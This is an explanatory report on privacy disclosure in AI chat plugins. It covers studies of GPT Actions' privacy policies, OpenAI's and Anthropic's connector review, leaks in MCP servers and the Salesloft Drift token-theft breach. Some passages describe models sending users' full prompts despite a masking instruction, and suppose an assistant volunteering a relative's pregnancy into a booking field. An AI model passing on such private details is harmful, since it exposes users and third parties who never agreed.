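The paper's abstract describes that 5.8% of Actions as "clearly disclosing" their practices, but the count includes Actions with vague disclosures, such as Show Me, whose ten disclosures were all vague. The share with entirely clear policies must therefore be lower.

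A larger error may run in the other direction, because the method sometimes missed disclosures. Two reviewers checked it on 625 items of data and found that it caught about 99% of the undisclosed ones, but that about 13% of the items it flagged as undisclosed were actually in the policy. Together with the overall accuracy of 87%, these rates imply that policies disclosed about 150 of the 625 items and that the method missed about 70 of those disclosures. These estimates are rough because the published rates are averages. An Action counted toward the 5.8% only if every item was judged to be at least vaguely disclosed, so a single mistaken flag excluded it. The true share could therefore be considerably higher.

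Carrillo and colleagues gave each GPT a single label for its disclosure. A GPT was "complete" if its privacy policy explicitly mentioned every type of personal data that the GPT could send. It was "partial" if the policy covered only some types or used a general phrase such as "personal information". It was "broken" if the policy was missing or inaccessible, or mentioned none of the data. Of the 5,286 GPTs, 15% were complete, 42.7% partial and 37.9% broken. The rest had policies in languages other than English, which the software could not process.

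The results for email addresses show what these labels can and can't establish. The team labelled 398 GPTs that asked for one:

| Label for the GPT | Number | What this reveals about the email address |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 13 | The policy mentions it |
| Partial | 154 | The policy may mention it and omit something else, or may mention only "personal information" |
| Broken | 231 | The policy is unusable or doesn't mention it |

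Only 3% of these GPTs had complete disclosure. In at least 58%, a user who looked for the policy would not have learned that the GPT could send her email address to another company. The partial cases are harder to interpret because the label applies to the whole GPT. A booking GPT would be partial if its policy covered email addresses but omitted a language setting, or if it covered other data but not email addresses. Carrillo and colleagues write that policies often disclose email addresses, but these figures alone don't show that.

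Disclosure was no better for more revealing data. The team labelled 44 GPTs that requested a CV or its contents, and none had a policy that fully disclosed this. Users had held 972,649 conversations with GPTs that requested this data, although many may not have involved sending a CV. For fields that could collect the conversation itself, only about one GPT in 200 had a policy that mentioned it.

The headline figure of 15% needs the most correction, because 753 of the 792 GPTs it represents sent no personal data that the researchers could detect. A GPT that converts cups to grams, for example, has no personal data to disclose, so it can get the "complete" label even if its developer explained nothing.

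That leaves 39 GPTs that collected personal data and fully disclosed it, about 1% of the at least 3,932 GPTs in the study with one or more personal fields. This measure is strict, because an unmentioned language setting counts as a failure. Few users would mind that omission, but none of the 1,434 labelled GPTs with a language field achieved complete disclosure.

### Why 5.8% and 15% measure different things

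The two teams counted different things over roughly the same period, so their results of 5.8% and 15% are neither competing estimates nor evidence that disclosure improved.

| | Wu and colleagues: 5.8% | Carrillo and colleagues: 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Actions | GPTs |
| Data that the policy had to cover | All types, personal or not | Personal or sensitive data only |
| Vague wording | Counts as disclosure | Makes the GPT partial at best |
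| No personal data requested | The policy must still cover whatever the Action collects | Can count as complete |

Suppose a GPT's only Action takes the name of a football team and returns the team's latest score. If the privacy policy doesn't mention team names, the Action fails the 5.8% test. The GPT can still pass the 15% test, because a team name isn't personal data. Privacy law is closer to the 15% test, since it doesn't require a company to list every harmless input.

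Carrillo and colleagues attribute their higher figure to this difference in scope. Their explanation is correct but partial, since nearly all of their complete cases are among the 753 GPTs that requested no personal data. Among GPTs that did request personal data, their figure is about 1%, lower than 5.8%.

The studies all found that full disclosure was rare. The exact share depends on whether vague wording counts as disclosure and which data a policy should cover, so a single percentage would be misleading.

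### Borrowed policies and builders who expected redaction

Many developers seem to have treated the privacy policy as a formality. Wu and colleagues found that 38.56% of the policies appeared more than once for different Actions. Among policies that recurred at least four times, only 19.2% of the duplicates occurred because the Actions belonged to the same company. A third were the policies of other services, such as Google or GitHub, 27% were empty, and 5.3% were OpenAI's own policy. In another 3.8%, the link led to a tracking pixel, a tiny image that can record who opens it, so users who tried to read the policy might have been tracked.

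Carrillo and colleagues saw the same habits. They counted 388 policy links to Google's domain, 155 to GitHub's and 142 to the Canadian government's. The Canadian links led to legislation instead of a policy. A few of the Google and GitHub links may have led to original policies that developers hosted there. Another 582 policies came from websites that generate them from templates, and these were often too general to describe what a particular GPT did.

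Using another company's privacy policy can be worse than having an incomplete one. If a recipe plugin uses Google's policy, users can learn what Google does with data but not what the plugin's operator does. A blank policy also gives the US Federal Trade Commission no published promise to enforce.

Inexperience probably explains much of this. Wu and colleagues found that 1.93% of GPTs with Actions included OpenAI Profile, which OpenAI had supplied as an example for builders to learn from. Others included a demonstration Action for a fictional pet shop. The builders had apparently forgotten to remove these examples, and they may not have thought hard about how long they keep users' email addresses either.

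Some builders considered privacy but expected somebody else to protect it. Carrillo and colleagues describe a field called "original_text", which collected the user's original request in order to improve the service. In its description, the builder asked for sensitive details such as names to be replaced with asterisks, apparently assuming that ChatGPT would do this before sending the text.

The researchers tested this assumption by copying three Actions from their dataset and running the servers themselves, so that they could see exactly what arrived:

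- The weather service had one location field. It received the location as the user had typed it, and nothing if she had not given one. ChatGPT added no location of its own, whereas OpenAI now documents a coarse location among the data it attaches to plugin calls.
- The service with the "original_text" field received the user's full prompt, personal information included, despite the instruction to mask it. When the researchers removed the field, no conversation text arrived.
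- The CV service had many fields, including contact details, salary and past jobs. The model tried to fill all of them from the prompt and left blank the ones for which it found nothing.

The test covered three services and a handful of manual conversations, so it can't show how often each outcome occurs, and a newer model might follow a masking instruction more reliably. But it shows that the instruction was not a dependable safeguard. It also supports the inference from the specifications, because what the model disclosed depended largely on the fields a developer defined.

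Carrillo and colleagues treat the builder's expectation as a misconception because OpenAI's rules made builders responsible for safeguards. That is a fair reading of the rules, but the builder could not have masked anything before it reached her server, since only OpenAI handled the text before then. To protect the user, she could have left out the field, or OpenAI could have masked the text before sending it, but neither did.

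### What the specifications leave out

A specification describes the data that a server is ready to receive, but not what happens to the data afterwards. Carrillo and colleagues exclude retention, later use and tracking through cookies from their study. Two restaurant plugins with identical fields and policies would therefore get the same label, even if one developer deleted special requests the morning after the meal and the other kept them for ten years and sold them.

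A "complete" disclosure label means only that the policy named the types of data, which falls well short of compliance with data-protection law. The researchers did not check whether the policy's statements about purposes, recipients or storage were true. A "broken" label doesn't prove misuse either, since a hobbyist whose policy link has expired may store nothing.

The specification can fail to identify everyone who receives the data. Zapier's Action, which appeared in 5.65% of GPTs with Actions, could pass requests on to thousands of other services. The specification would show that data went to Zapier, but not where it went next, because that depended on the task.

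The studies also offer little evidence on who bore the consequences. They document rule-breaking that OpenAI could have acted on, but they don't identify a particular user who was harmed or a developer who was held responsible. Wu and colleagues tested GPTs in places where privacy law gives people a right to opt out of certain uses of their data, and found no controls for opting out.

### Review in the current directory

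Both datasets come from a period when listing a GPT was easy. In December 2025, OpenAI opened submissions for a new directory in which it approves plugins before publication. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that the catalogue grew from 122 apps that month to 888 by early May 2026, with both totals including 32 of OpenAI's own older apps. The catalogue gained 369 apps in March 2026 alone, or about 12 a day, and reviewers would also have had to handle any submissions they rejected.

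As of early December 2026, no one appears to have repeated the comparison of fields and privacy policies for this directory. The 5.8% and 15% figures describe the GPT Store in 2024, not today's plugins. Review may have improved the disclosure rate a great deal, but no published measurement shows whether it has.

The process addresses several of the failures the researchers found. When a developer uploads a plugin, software checks the listing and reads the server's tool definitions. The links must work and identify the same publisher as the submission, which should exclude empty pages and policies borrowed from Google. The developer must also place a code on the server's domain to prove that she controls it. OpenAI allows only one connected server per plugin, so a builder can no longer attach an advertising company's server alongside her own, as Healthy Chef's builder did with Adzedek.

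After these automated checks, human reviewers test the plugin with the developer's test materials and can consider automated findings that the developer has left unresolved. OpenAI tells developers only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so people probably inspect some plugins more closely than others. OpenAI advises developers whose plugins fail on privacy to run realistic requests and list all the user data the plugin returns, including data meant for debugging.

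After publication, OpenAI checks plugins mostly with automated scans, so a plugin approved with fields for a date and party size could later add a free-text field without a new submission. OpenAI requires a new upload for changes to the listing, but the listing only links to the privacy policy, so the developer can change the policy at any time without a new upload.

| Problem in the 2024 studies | OpenAI's current rule | Where a check could find it |
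|---|---|---|
| A field asks for a password | Prohibited | In the tool definition |
| A field takes the whole conversation | Prohibited | In the definition, unless the developer describes the field as something narrower |
| One tool can run operations that it doesn't list | Prohibited | In the definition or during testing |
| The policy omits data that the plugin handles | The policy must cover every category | In a comparison of the policy with the fields and test results |
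| An advertising company receives the query | Plugins may not serve advertisements or collect more than the request needs | In the chat, if an advertisement appears there |
| The developer keeps data longer than stated | Developers must follow their policies | Only on the developer's own systems |

In 2024, researchers could see that Healthy Chef sent data to Adzedek, an advertising service, because Adzedek's Action was part of the GPT's public description. Today the developer of a recipe app could forward a user's query to an advertising service from her own server, where OpenAI's scans can't detect it and a repeat of the 2024 studies would miss it.

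Part of a plugin's code runs in the panel that users see inside the chat, and this code can send messages to the model, such as a request to summarize results. Wang and colleagues found that many plugins generate these messages while running, often from material that the developer's server has just returned. They conclude that reviewers cannot predict the messages by inspecting the code before publication. The server's own code, which OpenAI doesn't store, is even harder to review.

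The same limit applies to data going to the developer, for a simpler reason. A reviewer can approve a field called "special requests", but its contents depend on conversations that haven't happened yet. OpenAI asks developers to fill their test accounts with sample data instead of real customers' data, which protects customers, but the reviewer might then see "window seat, please" in the field and reasonably approve it. The model could later use the same field to disclose to a restaurant that a user's sister is pregnant.

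## Claude's connectors, a reviewed directory and an unreviewed way in

Anthropic calls Claude's plugins "connectors". Users can choose one from the Connectors Directory, which held over 300 third-party connectors in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* (2026). They can also add a custom connector by pasting in the address of almost any MCP server on the public internet. Both kinds run on the same technology, but they differ in what Anthropic has asked of the developer and how much of that it has checked.

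### What developers promise Anthropic

A developer who wants a listing must follow Anthropic's Software Directory Policy, which lets a connector collect only the data from the user's context that it needs to work. The connector must not collect extra conversation data, "even for logging purposes", or extract anything from Claude's memory, chat history, conversation summaries or the user's files. A restaurant connector could therefore ask for a date, a party size and probably any special requests, but not for the last ten messages to help its developer investigate failed bookings.

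An earlier version of Anthropic's rules said that servers "should" collect only necessary data and "should not" try to access previous chats. The current policy uses "must" for both. It also requires connectors to protect the privacy interests of third parties, which would include the pregnant sister in the birthday dinner example. But the ban on extracting data covers what a connector asks for, so the booking company wouldn't violate it if Claude volunteered the pregnancy in a special-requests box.

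Any connector that collects user data or connects to a remote service needs a privacy policy explaining what data it collects, how it uses the data and how long it keeps it. Developers must also verify that they own or control every domain their software connects to. Read literally, that rule would stop a recipe connector from passing queries to an advertising company. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't ask for technical proof of domain ownership. Developers only state on the submission form whether the underlying service is their own, a partner's that they have permission to use, or one they don't control.

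The Software Directory Terms turn much of this into warranties, which are contractual guarantees. Under them, the developer guarantees to Anthropic that:

- it has the rights it needs to offer the software;
- the software and its ordinary use comply with the law and the directory policy;
- the information it gives Anthropic is accurate and up to date;
- it will follow its own privacy policy, and that policy clearly describes what the developer and any third parties collect, use and share.

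The developer also indemnifies Anthropic against claims "arising from or related to" the software or users' interactions with it, and Anthropic gives no indemnity in return. As in OpenAI's terms, the developer's indemnity has no cap and no exception for harm that the platform partly caused. Anthropic may test a connector at any time but accepts no duty to monitor one.

Anthropic's rules on how developers later use the data they collect are weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI's contract forbids the booking company from using special requests to target advertisements, even if its privacy policy discloses the practice. Anthropic limits what a connector may collect and bars connectors that serve advertisements, but it has no equally direct limit on what a developer does with data it had good reason to collect. Anthropic could still invoke its general requirement to follow "privacy best practices", or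 remove the connector, which it may do for any reason.

### From submission to a label

In July 2025, Anthropic described the directory as "a trusted place to discover quality MCP servers". A listing now means less than that, because connectors get a Community label by default, which means Anthropic has screened them but not reviewed them in depth. Anthropic gives a Verified label to connectors whose tools it has tested.

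To submit a connector, a developer with a paid Claude plan enters the server's address in Anthropic's portal, which loads the server's tools and flags any that lack a title or annotation. The developer links to a privacy policy and states whether the connector handles personal health data or sponsored content. The developer then confirms that they have run every tool and accepts seven policy statements, including one on conversation data. Software then scans the submission, and the connector normally goes into the directory without human review.

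Anthropic may move a connector up to Verified review if it is flagged as highly useful to Claude users. Reviewers then run a functional test of each of the connector's tools. Choosing by usefulness is a reasonable way to ration reviewers' time and probably favors the connectors with the most users. But a rarely used connector for therapy notes might never get this review, even though it could handle far more sensitive data than a popular one for train times. Anthropic also warns that verification "isn't a security audit".

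The directory policy still requires every developer to provide a test account with sample data, but in the current process a reviewer asks for access only if the listing goes to Verified review. When a Community connector requires sign-in, Anthropic can apparently list it before any reviewer has signed in.

Tool annotations, such as the read-only label, get more attention. In April 2026, an Anthropic help page listed missing annotations as the top cause of rejection, at 30%. Annotations matter for privacy because Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user each time. But the label only describes what the tool does to the developer's data, not how the developer handles the user's data.

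The 30% figure is evidence that review caught many mechanical errors that software can find easily. It doesn't show that Anthropic neglected data practices, because the page didn't break down the other 70%, some of which may have been privacy failures. A missing annotation also led to immediate rejection, so a submission could have failed on that before anyone looked at its privacy policy. The figure doesn't measure how many bad connectors got through. It also predates the Community label, and the share is probably lower today because the portal now flags missing annotations before submission.

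Anthropic's policy refers to "initial and ongoing reviews". But in July 2026, Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that developers could add or change tools without resubmitting, and that there was "no scheduled re-review". Both can be true if, for example, Anthropic rechecks connectors after complaints. Anthropic tells developers that a reviewer must approve changes to the listing itself. The booking company therefore needs approval to reword its one-line description, but not to add a field for guests' medical needs. OpenAI's daily scans should at least detect the new field.

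### Adding a connector by its address

The unreviewed route is at least as old as the directory. In May 2025, Anthropic's *About Custom Integrations Using Remote MCP* described it as a test feature for some paid plans and warned that Anthropic had not verified the services. The route is now open to everyone, though free users can add only one custom connector, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*.

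The user enters the connector's name and address, chooses how to sign in, and connects. A developer can also send her a link that fills in the name and address. Anthropic then notifies her that these details came from an external link, and she has to confirm them. On company plans, only an owner or someone with a suitable admin role can add the connector. Each employee then connects individually.

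| | Verified | Community | Custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's checks before listing | Automatic scan and a test of each tool | Automatic scan, sometimes a person's review | None |
| What the user sees | A checkmark | A Community label and a reminder that review was limited | Usually a Custom label |
| How she finds it | The directory, or a suggestion from Claude | The directory, or a suggestion from Claude | An address or link from elsewhere |
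| Who can change its tools | The developer, at any time | The developer, at any time | The developer, at any time |
| Who can remove it | Anthropic from the directory; the user or her organisation from Claude | Anthropic from the directory; the user or her organisation from Claude | The user or her organisation |

The labels don't always show reliably what Anthropic has checked. If a custom connector's address is on the same domain as a listed service, Claude shows that service's name and branding instead of "Custom". Anthropic gives the example of a company's workspace on Workato, an automation service. Employees could easily mistake it for the version in the directory. Conversely, when a listed developer moves its server, existing connections to the old address keep working, but Claude starts to show them as custom.

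The user may also connect without seeing a privacy policy. In April 2026, Anthropic told developers that only a sign-in screen could guarantee that users saw the developers' terms. Resy's connector doesn't require sign-in, so a diner might have to look for its policy through the directory listing. A custom connector may not have a listing.

A connector removed from the directory may still be usable in Claude, because Anthropic lets anyone with a connector's address add it as a custom connector, even if it isn't listed. A developer expelled for misusing data could therefore email its former users a link for adding the connector back. Anthropic should be able to block the address, since Claude contacts all remote connectors from Anthropic's servers. But the steps Anthropic documents for removing custom connectors are for users and organisations to take, and it asks people to report malicious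 servers through its bug bounty programme.

### Access scopes and Anthropic's own records

An access token's scopes determine what Claude can do in a user's account. With a restaurant-booking account, one scope might let Claude read the user's reservations, another might let it cancel them, and a third might let it see the user's saved phone number.

Claude first contacts the server without a token. The server rejects the request, and its response can list the scopes it needs. Claude then sends the user to a sign-in page to approve those scopes. If the response lists none, Claude requests every scope the server advertises. Anthropic warns developers that this "can produce an over-broad consent prompt".

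In April 2026, Anthropic documented a potentially wider fallback, to the scopes published by the sign-in system, which it acknowledged "may be broader than the connector strictly needs". A company might use one sign-in system for its booking site, loyalty scheme and staff accounts, so the published scopes could include permissions unrelated to finding a table.

The sign-in rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025) recommend that AI apps use a fallback when a server doesn't specify scopes. In the forum post *Advertised Connected Apps scopes are not valid*, a developer describes the effect. Claude requested all six scopes that the developer's sign-in system advertised, including "email", "phone" and "full_access", and the developer doubted that Claude needed them all. One post can't establish how often this happens.

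The developer seems to bear most of the responsibility here. Claude can't determine which permissions a booking tool needs, but the developer can specify them in one line of the server's reply. Anthropic could require that line for listing, but its checklist for connector authors doesn't include it. Anthropic advises users to limit permission scopes where possible, although many sign-in pages only let a user approve the whole request or cancel.

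Anthropic keeps its own copy of what passes through a connector, including the parameters, data and responses of tool calls. For the birthday dinner, it would have the text of the special request and the restaurant's reply. It trains models on consumers' data only if they have opted in, and doesn't train on data from its Team and Enterprise plans. When the user disconnects, Anthropic deletes its copy of her access token, but the token remains valid on the developer's side until it expires.

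Claude discloses less metadata than ChatGPT. In April 2026, Anthropic said it did not forward users' IP addresses, user ids or other metadata to MCP servers, whereas ChatGPT attaches a coarse location and two ids to each call. A booking company would therefore have more trouble linking searches by a user who hadn't signed in if they came through Claude than through ChatGPT.

Anthropic could also use its logs to help enforce its own policy. The logs should show whether a connector, even an unreviewed one, has started to receive whole conversations. Anthropic's dashboard for developers mostly reports usage, errors and speed. Searching the logs for privacy problems would mean processing users' private messages again, but software could do much of that without showing the messages to staff.

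### Privacy leaks in public MCP servers

In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected the source code of 10,655 MCP servers from GitHub and seven public registries. Their software translated code in five programming languages into a common form, searched it for sensitive values such as passwords, access keys and email addresses, and traced whether those values could reach a log, an outgoing request or a tool's response. It also tried to exclude variables that only look sensitive, such as `tokens_used`, which counts how much text a model has processed.

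The software flagged 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and confirmed 192. If the same proportion holds for the rest, about 11.9% of all the servers had a leak by the researchers' definition. They also report observing no missed leaks, but they describe checking only servers the software had flagged, so they couldn't have found the ones it missed that way.

Most of the leaks were careless logging. A server could trigger more than one of the study's rules:

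| What the code did | Servers |
|---|---|
| Printed or logged a secret, such as a password or access key | 1,110 |
| Printed or logged personal data, such as an email address or phone number | 628 |
| Contained a secret written directly into the code | 293 |
| Sent a sensitive value to an outside destination or into a tool's response | 43 |
| Read a sensitive file, such as one that stores keys | 18 |
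| Sent data from a sensitive file to an outside destination or into a tool's response | 10 |

The second row, which covers 5.9% of the servers, is the most relevant to someone booking dinner. How much harm such a log does depends on where the server runs. If it runs on the user's own computer, her phone number is saved in a file there. If the developer hosts it, the developer's staff and perhaps a logging company can read the number, and it may stay in the log after she deletes her booking. The study's totals don't separate locally run servers from hosted ones.

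The researchers' definition of a leak is also broad. One of their three case studies is a server that puts a key for Brave's search service in the header of an outgoing request. The request probably goes to Brave, in which case this is the normal way to use the key. The broad definition has very little effect on the headline figure, since few servers triggered the rules about sending data out.

The 12.4% rate is a poor estimate for Anthropic's directory, which was not among the seven registries. Yan and colleagues studied about 35 times as many servers as the directory listed in June 2026, and anyone can publish code on GitHub, including students and people who soon abandon their projects. The rate also ranged from 8.8% to 18.1% between registries, so even the public registries don't represent one another well. Directory connectors probably do better, because more of them come from established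 companies with security staff. Anthropic's review is unlikely to be the direct reason, because reviewers who test a tool from outside can't see what its server logs. The study may be a closer guide to the custom route, where users can add servers they found in these registries, though they can add a server by address only if it is running online.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 live MCP servers on the public internet over four rounds in July 2026 and probed 414 of them. Of those 414, 91.8% did not use OAuth, the standard sign-in method. A lack of sign-in isn't always a flaw, because a server that offers only public information, such as restaurant opening hours, doesn't need it. Anthropic accepts such servers too.

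Padilla also found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. Some may have been offline briefly or moved to a new address. But a user whose custom connector disappears may have nobody she can ask to delete her data.

### Should the unreviewed route stay open?

The strongest argument for custom connectors is that companies need them for private tools. A restaurant chain might want Claude to check stock levels in its own database, and it has no reason to list that tool publicly. Anthropic doesn't offer separate directories for individual organisations and directs them to custom connectors instead. The chain can inspect a server it built itself, and as the employer it already has legal duties for the data involved.

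The other main argument for allowing unreviewed connectors is choice. Anthropic can refuse a listing for any reason, and it excludes some lawful products, such as connectors that transfer money. In April 2026, it couldn't promise to answer every submission. If the directory were the only way in, a small developer's access to Claude's users would depend on a company that might be slow, mistaken or building a competing product. MCP is an open standard partly so that developers don't need each platform's permission. A user who couldn't connect a server to Claude could also connect it to a less careful AI app instead.

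These arguments are stronger for companies than for individuals. At a company, an administrator decides which connectors to add and may have a security team to consult. Someone using Claude at home may have only a web address and a stranger's recommendation. Even if she reads the warnings carefully, she can't inspect the developer's databases. Some of the risk also falls on people who made no choice, such as her sister.

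Developers can also use the custom route to offer a more powerful version of a product. Anthropic supports listing a connector with safe defaults and giving business customers a separate address with "elevated permissions". That may suit a business whose administrator understands the difference, but Anthropic hasn't reviewed the version with more access to data.

Anthropic could keep allowing unreviewed connectors and still restrict what Claude sends through them. It already does this in a small way. Some custom connectors let an organisation attach a fixed credential to each request under a label called a header name, and Anthropic must approve any unusual name before Claude will send it to an outside server. A rule for free text would do more for privacy. Claude could show users the exact text before sending it to an unlisted server, even if the developer has labelled the tool read-only.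 Users could still add any connector they liked, and they could delete private details, such as a line about a relative, before the text was sent.

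## The Salesloft Drift breach and stolen access through an AI chat plugin

Checking the text before Claude sends it protects only data that leaves in a message. Some plugins also hold an access token for data stored elsewhere, and anyone who gets the token can collect that data without the user typing or approving anything. In August 2025, an intruder used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy records belonging to many of those companies.

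Drift is a product of Salesloft, which makes sales software. Salesloft's clients could connect Drift to Salesforce, where they kept records about their own customers. Salesforce was the platform, Drift the plugin and Salesloft the developer, although Salesforce is mainly a business database, not a chatbot. Salesloft held tokens for data on the platform, whereas in the birthday dinner example the platform, ChatGPT, held a token for the diner's account with the booking company. The developer of an AI plugin that reads a user's email or calendar may be in Salesloft's position, because its server may store a token for the user's account.

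### How the intruder reached the clients' records

The intruder had access to Salesloft's systems for months before the thefts. According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code storage service, between March and June 2025 and downloaded some of its contents. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for clients' connections. These findings come from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, but the public knows them mostly from Salesloft's summaries.

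*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's investigators, dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. The number that lost data could be lower.

The intruder copied customer accounts, staff details, sales records and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Many clients lost fairly ordinary business data. Tenable, a security company, reported losing names, work email addresses, phone numbers and information from support cases. The data stolen from some other clients was far more sensitive. PLANADVISER reported that the thefts from OneDigital, an investment adviser, involved up to 28,414 people and included names and Social Security numbers.

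Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published the most detailed account by a client. The intruder first entered its Salesforce records on 12 August and took the text of its support cases five days later, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to put passwords or keys in support requests, but some had done so anyway. Cloudflare also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. A restaurant plugin's special-requests box has the same weakness, because users can type in sensitive details that it doesn't ask for.

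Several companies could cut off access, and they did so in stages:

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens for Salesforce, and Salesloft posts its first notice |
| 27 August | Salesforce announces that it has disabled Drift's connection |
| 28 August | Salesforce disables all of Salesloft's other connections; Google announces that it has revoked tokens for Drift Email, a related product |
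| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back |

Revoking the tokens made the stolen copies useless but didn't secure the system that had stored them. In its first notice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* dates to 20 August, Salesloft asked clients to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant later dated the end of the intrusion to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. Clients who reconnected promptly therefore gave new tokens to a system that Salesloft had not yet secured. No public evidence shows that the intruder stole those tokens too, and Mandiant's end date may reflect only the shutdown.

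Salesloft also underestimated the scope at first, telling clients that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

### Why a stolen token works

Salesforce states in its *Security Advisories* that the incident "did not stem from a vulnerability within the core Salesforce platform", and Google's investigators agree. The intruder didn't need to break into Salesforce, because a client had already told Salesforce to give its records to whoever presented Drift's token. Salesforce's servers checked the token, found it genuine and returned the data, as they would have for Drift.

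Access tokens often expire within hours. So that people don't have to sign in again each time, many services also issue a refresh token, which a plugin can exchange for new access tokens. This lets a chat agent keep working overnight, when nobody at the client is there to sign in. But the intruder stole both kinds of token from Drift, and a thief can use a refresh token in the same way until it expires or someone revokes it.

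The harm also depends on what the token can access and where it can be used. Forrester's *The Implications Of Salesloft’s Drift Data Breach* cites overly permissive plugin access and the need to replace tokens regularly. A connector that requests every available scope creates the same kind of risk, and Claude's connectors can do this when a developer specifies no scopes.

Limiting the internet addresses from which a token works might have stopped these thefts. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of addresses, and to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. A rule in Salesforce that rejected Drift's token from other addresses would have blocked the connections the investigators traced. Clari, which now shares the Trust Center with Salesloft, recommends such restrictions to its clients as a "simple, but highly effective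 measure". Clients could have set these restrictions, and Salesforce could have encouraged them or made them the default.

### Who had to tell whom

The legal roles varied with the client and the country, but under the GDPR they would probably have been these:

| Party | Probable role | Whom it had to tell | What it said about its responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the records | Data subjects, to whom the others owed duties | Nobody | Some have sued |
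| Client, such as Cloudflare | Controller of its customer records | Its regulator, unless a risk to people was unlikely, and the people themselves if the risk was high | Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools |
| Salesforce | Processor for the client | The client, without undue delay | The flaw was not in its platform |
| Salesloft | Processor for the client | The client, without undue delay | The intruder came through its systems; it apologised for the disruption |

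Salesforce and Salesloft were probably separate processors, because each customer chose to install Drift. Salesforce made a similar point after unusual activity in another plugin, Klue Battlecards, which its *Security Advisory* described as "installed by individual customers".

In the United States, most duties to notify people of a data breach come from state laws. These generally require a company that stores data for someone else to tell the data's owner, who then tells the people affected. This can take a long time when many companies are involved, because each may start investigating only after the previous one has notified it.

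Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August, three days after the revocation. Revoking first was sensible because it stopped the theft, but for those three days Cloudflare didn't know it needed to look for stolen passwords. Cloudflare told its own customers on 2 September, after searching the data to find out who was affected.

Elastic, a software company, reports that it checked its systems because it used Drift, although it had received no notification. Its Salesforce records were untouched, but it found that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email. Salesloft had announced that it had notified "all impacted customers". That may have been true of clients whose Salesforce data the intruder took, but a company in Elastic's position could easily have taken it to mean that it was unaffected.

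The people most at risk from the breach could be the last to hear about it. AppFolio sells software to property managers and kept some of their customers' data in its own Salesforce-type system for managing client relationships. A tenant in those records might know her property manager but not AppFolio, let alone Drift. According to the Maine Attorney General, the breach occurred on 8 August and AppFolio sent its notification letters on 6 October, 59 days later. AppFolio (2025) told Maine that the records might have contained names and Social Security numbers, but it couldn't identify which ones the intruder had received. It offered everyone it notified a year of free credit monitoring, although a stolen Social Security number remains useful to criminals for much longer.

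### The lawsuits and what remains undecided

The lawsuit most directly about Drift names its developer, Salesloft, and a client, AppFolio, as defendants. Caulder (2025) reported in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* that the plaintiffs filed it in federal court in Georgia over the alleged exposure of more than 72,000 people's personal information. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on who was at fault.

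Salesforce has faced many more lawsuits, but they are weaker evidence about Drift because many arose from a different campaign, in which criminals tricked clients' employees into giving them access. Security Boulevard's *Salesforce Faces Lawsuits Over Compromises of Third-Party Apps* (2025) reported at least 14 suits by September 2025, some of which also named clients such as TransUnion and Allianz Life.

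In one of these suits, the plaintiff describes Salesforce as the hub of a "hub-and-spoke" breach and its clients as the spokes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce Sued Over Data Breach Affecting 1.1 Million or More* (2025). If a court accepted this theory, it would matter for plugins because a platform might have to answer for a weakness that recurred across its clients, even if each client had approved its own connections.

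In its *Transfer Order and Order Denying Transfer* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, decided that 41 suits against Salesforce and its clients had too little in common to be managed together. It found that each breach involved a separate attack on a client, and noted that most of the complaints didn't mention Salesforce. The order didn't decide whether anyone was liable. Its reasoning would apply less well to Drift, where one intrusion exposed many clients, though most of the shared facts would concern Salesloft rather than Salesforce.

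A federal judge in California combined 13 suits against Salesforce in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Judge consolidates Salesforce data breach class actions in Northern California* (2026). The court's docket for *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation* shows that Salesforce asked the judge in May to dismiss the combined case and that a hearing was scheduled for 29 October. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December.

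An earlier case suggests that people can sue a software company even if they never dealt with it. Accellion sold a file-transfer product to organisations, and people whose data was exposed through it sued Accellion for negligence. Inside Class Actions' *California federal court finds plaintiffs plausibly alleged that cloud solution company owed* (2024) reports that a judge let the claim proceed because Accellion might have owed them a duty of care. A tenant suing Salesloft could make a similar argument. However, the judge decided only that the claim was plausible, and that ruling came more than three and a half years after the suit was filed.

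No court or regulator appears to have published a decision on who was legally responsible for the Drift thefts. Regulators don't always announce their inquiries, so some may still be under way. Public authorities have received breach notices and issued warnings, such as the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Widespread Data Theft Campaign Targeting Salesforce via Salesloft Drift Integrations* (2025), but these documents don't assign fault.

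The commercial consequences came faster. Salesforce removed Drift from AppExchange, its plugin marketplace. Martin reported in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce restored Salesloft's other connections but left Drift disconnected. Removing one plugin doesn't change what Salesforce requires of the others. Drift survived, and Salesloft was still adding suppliers for it in 2026.

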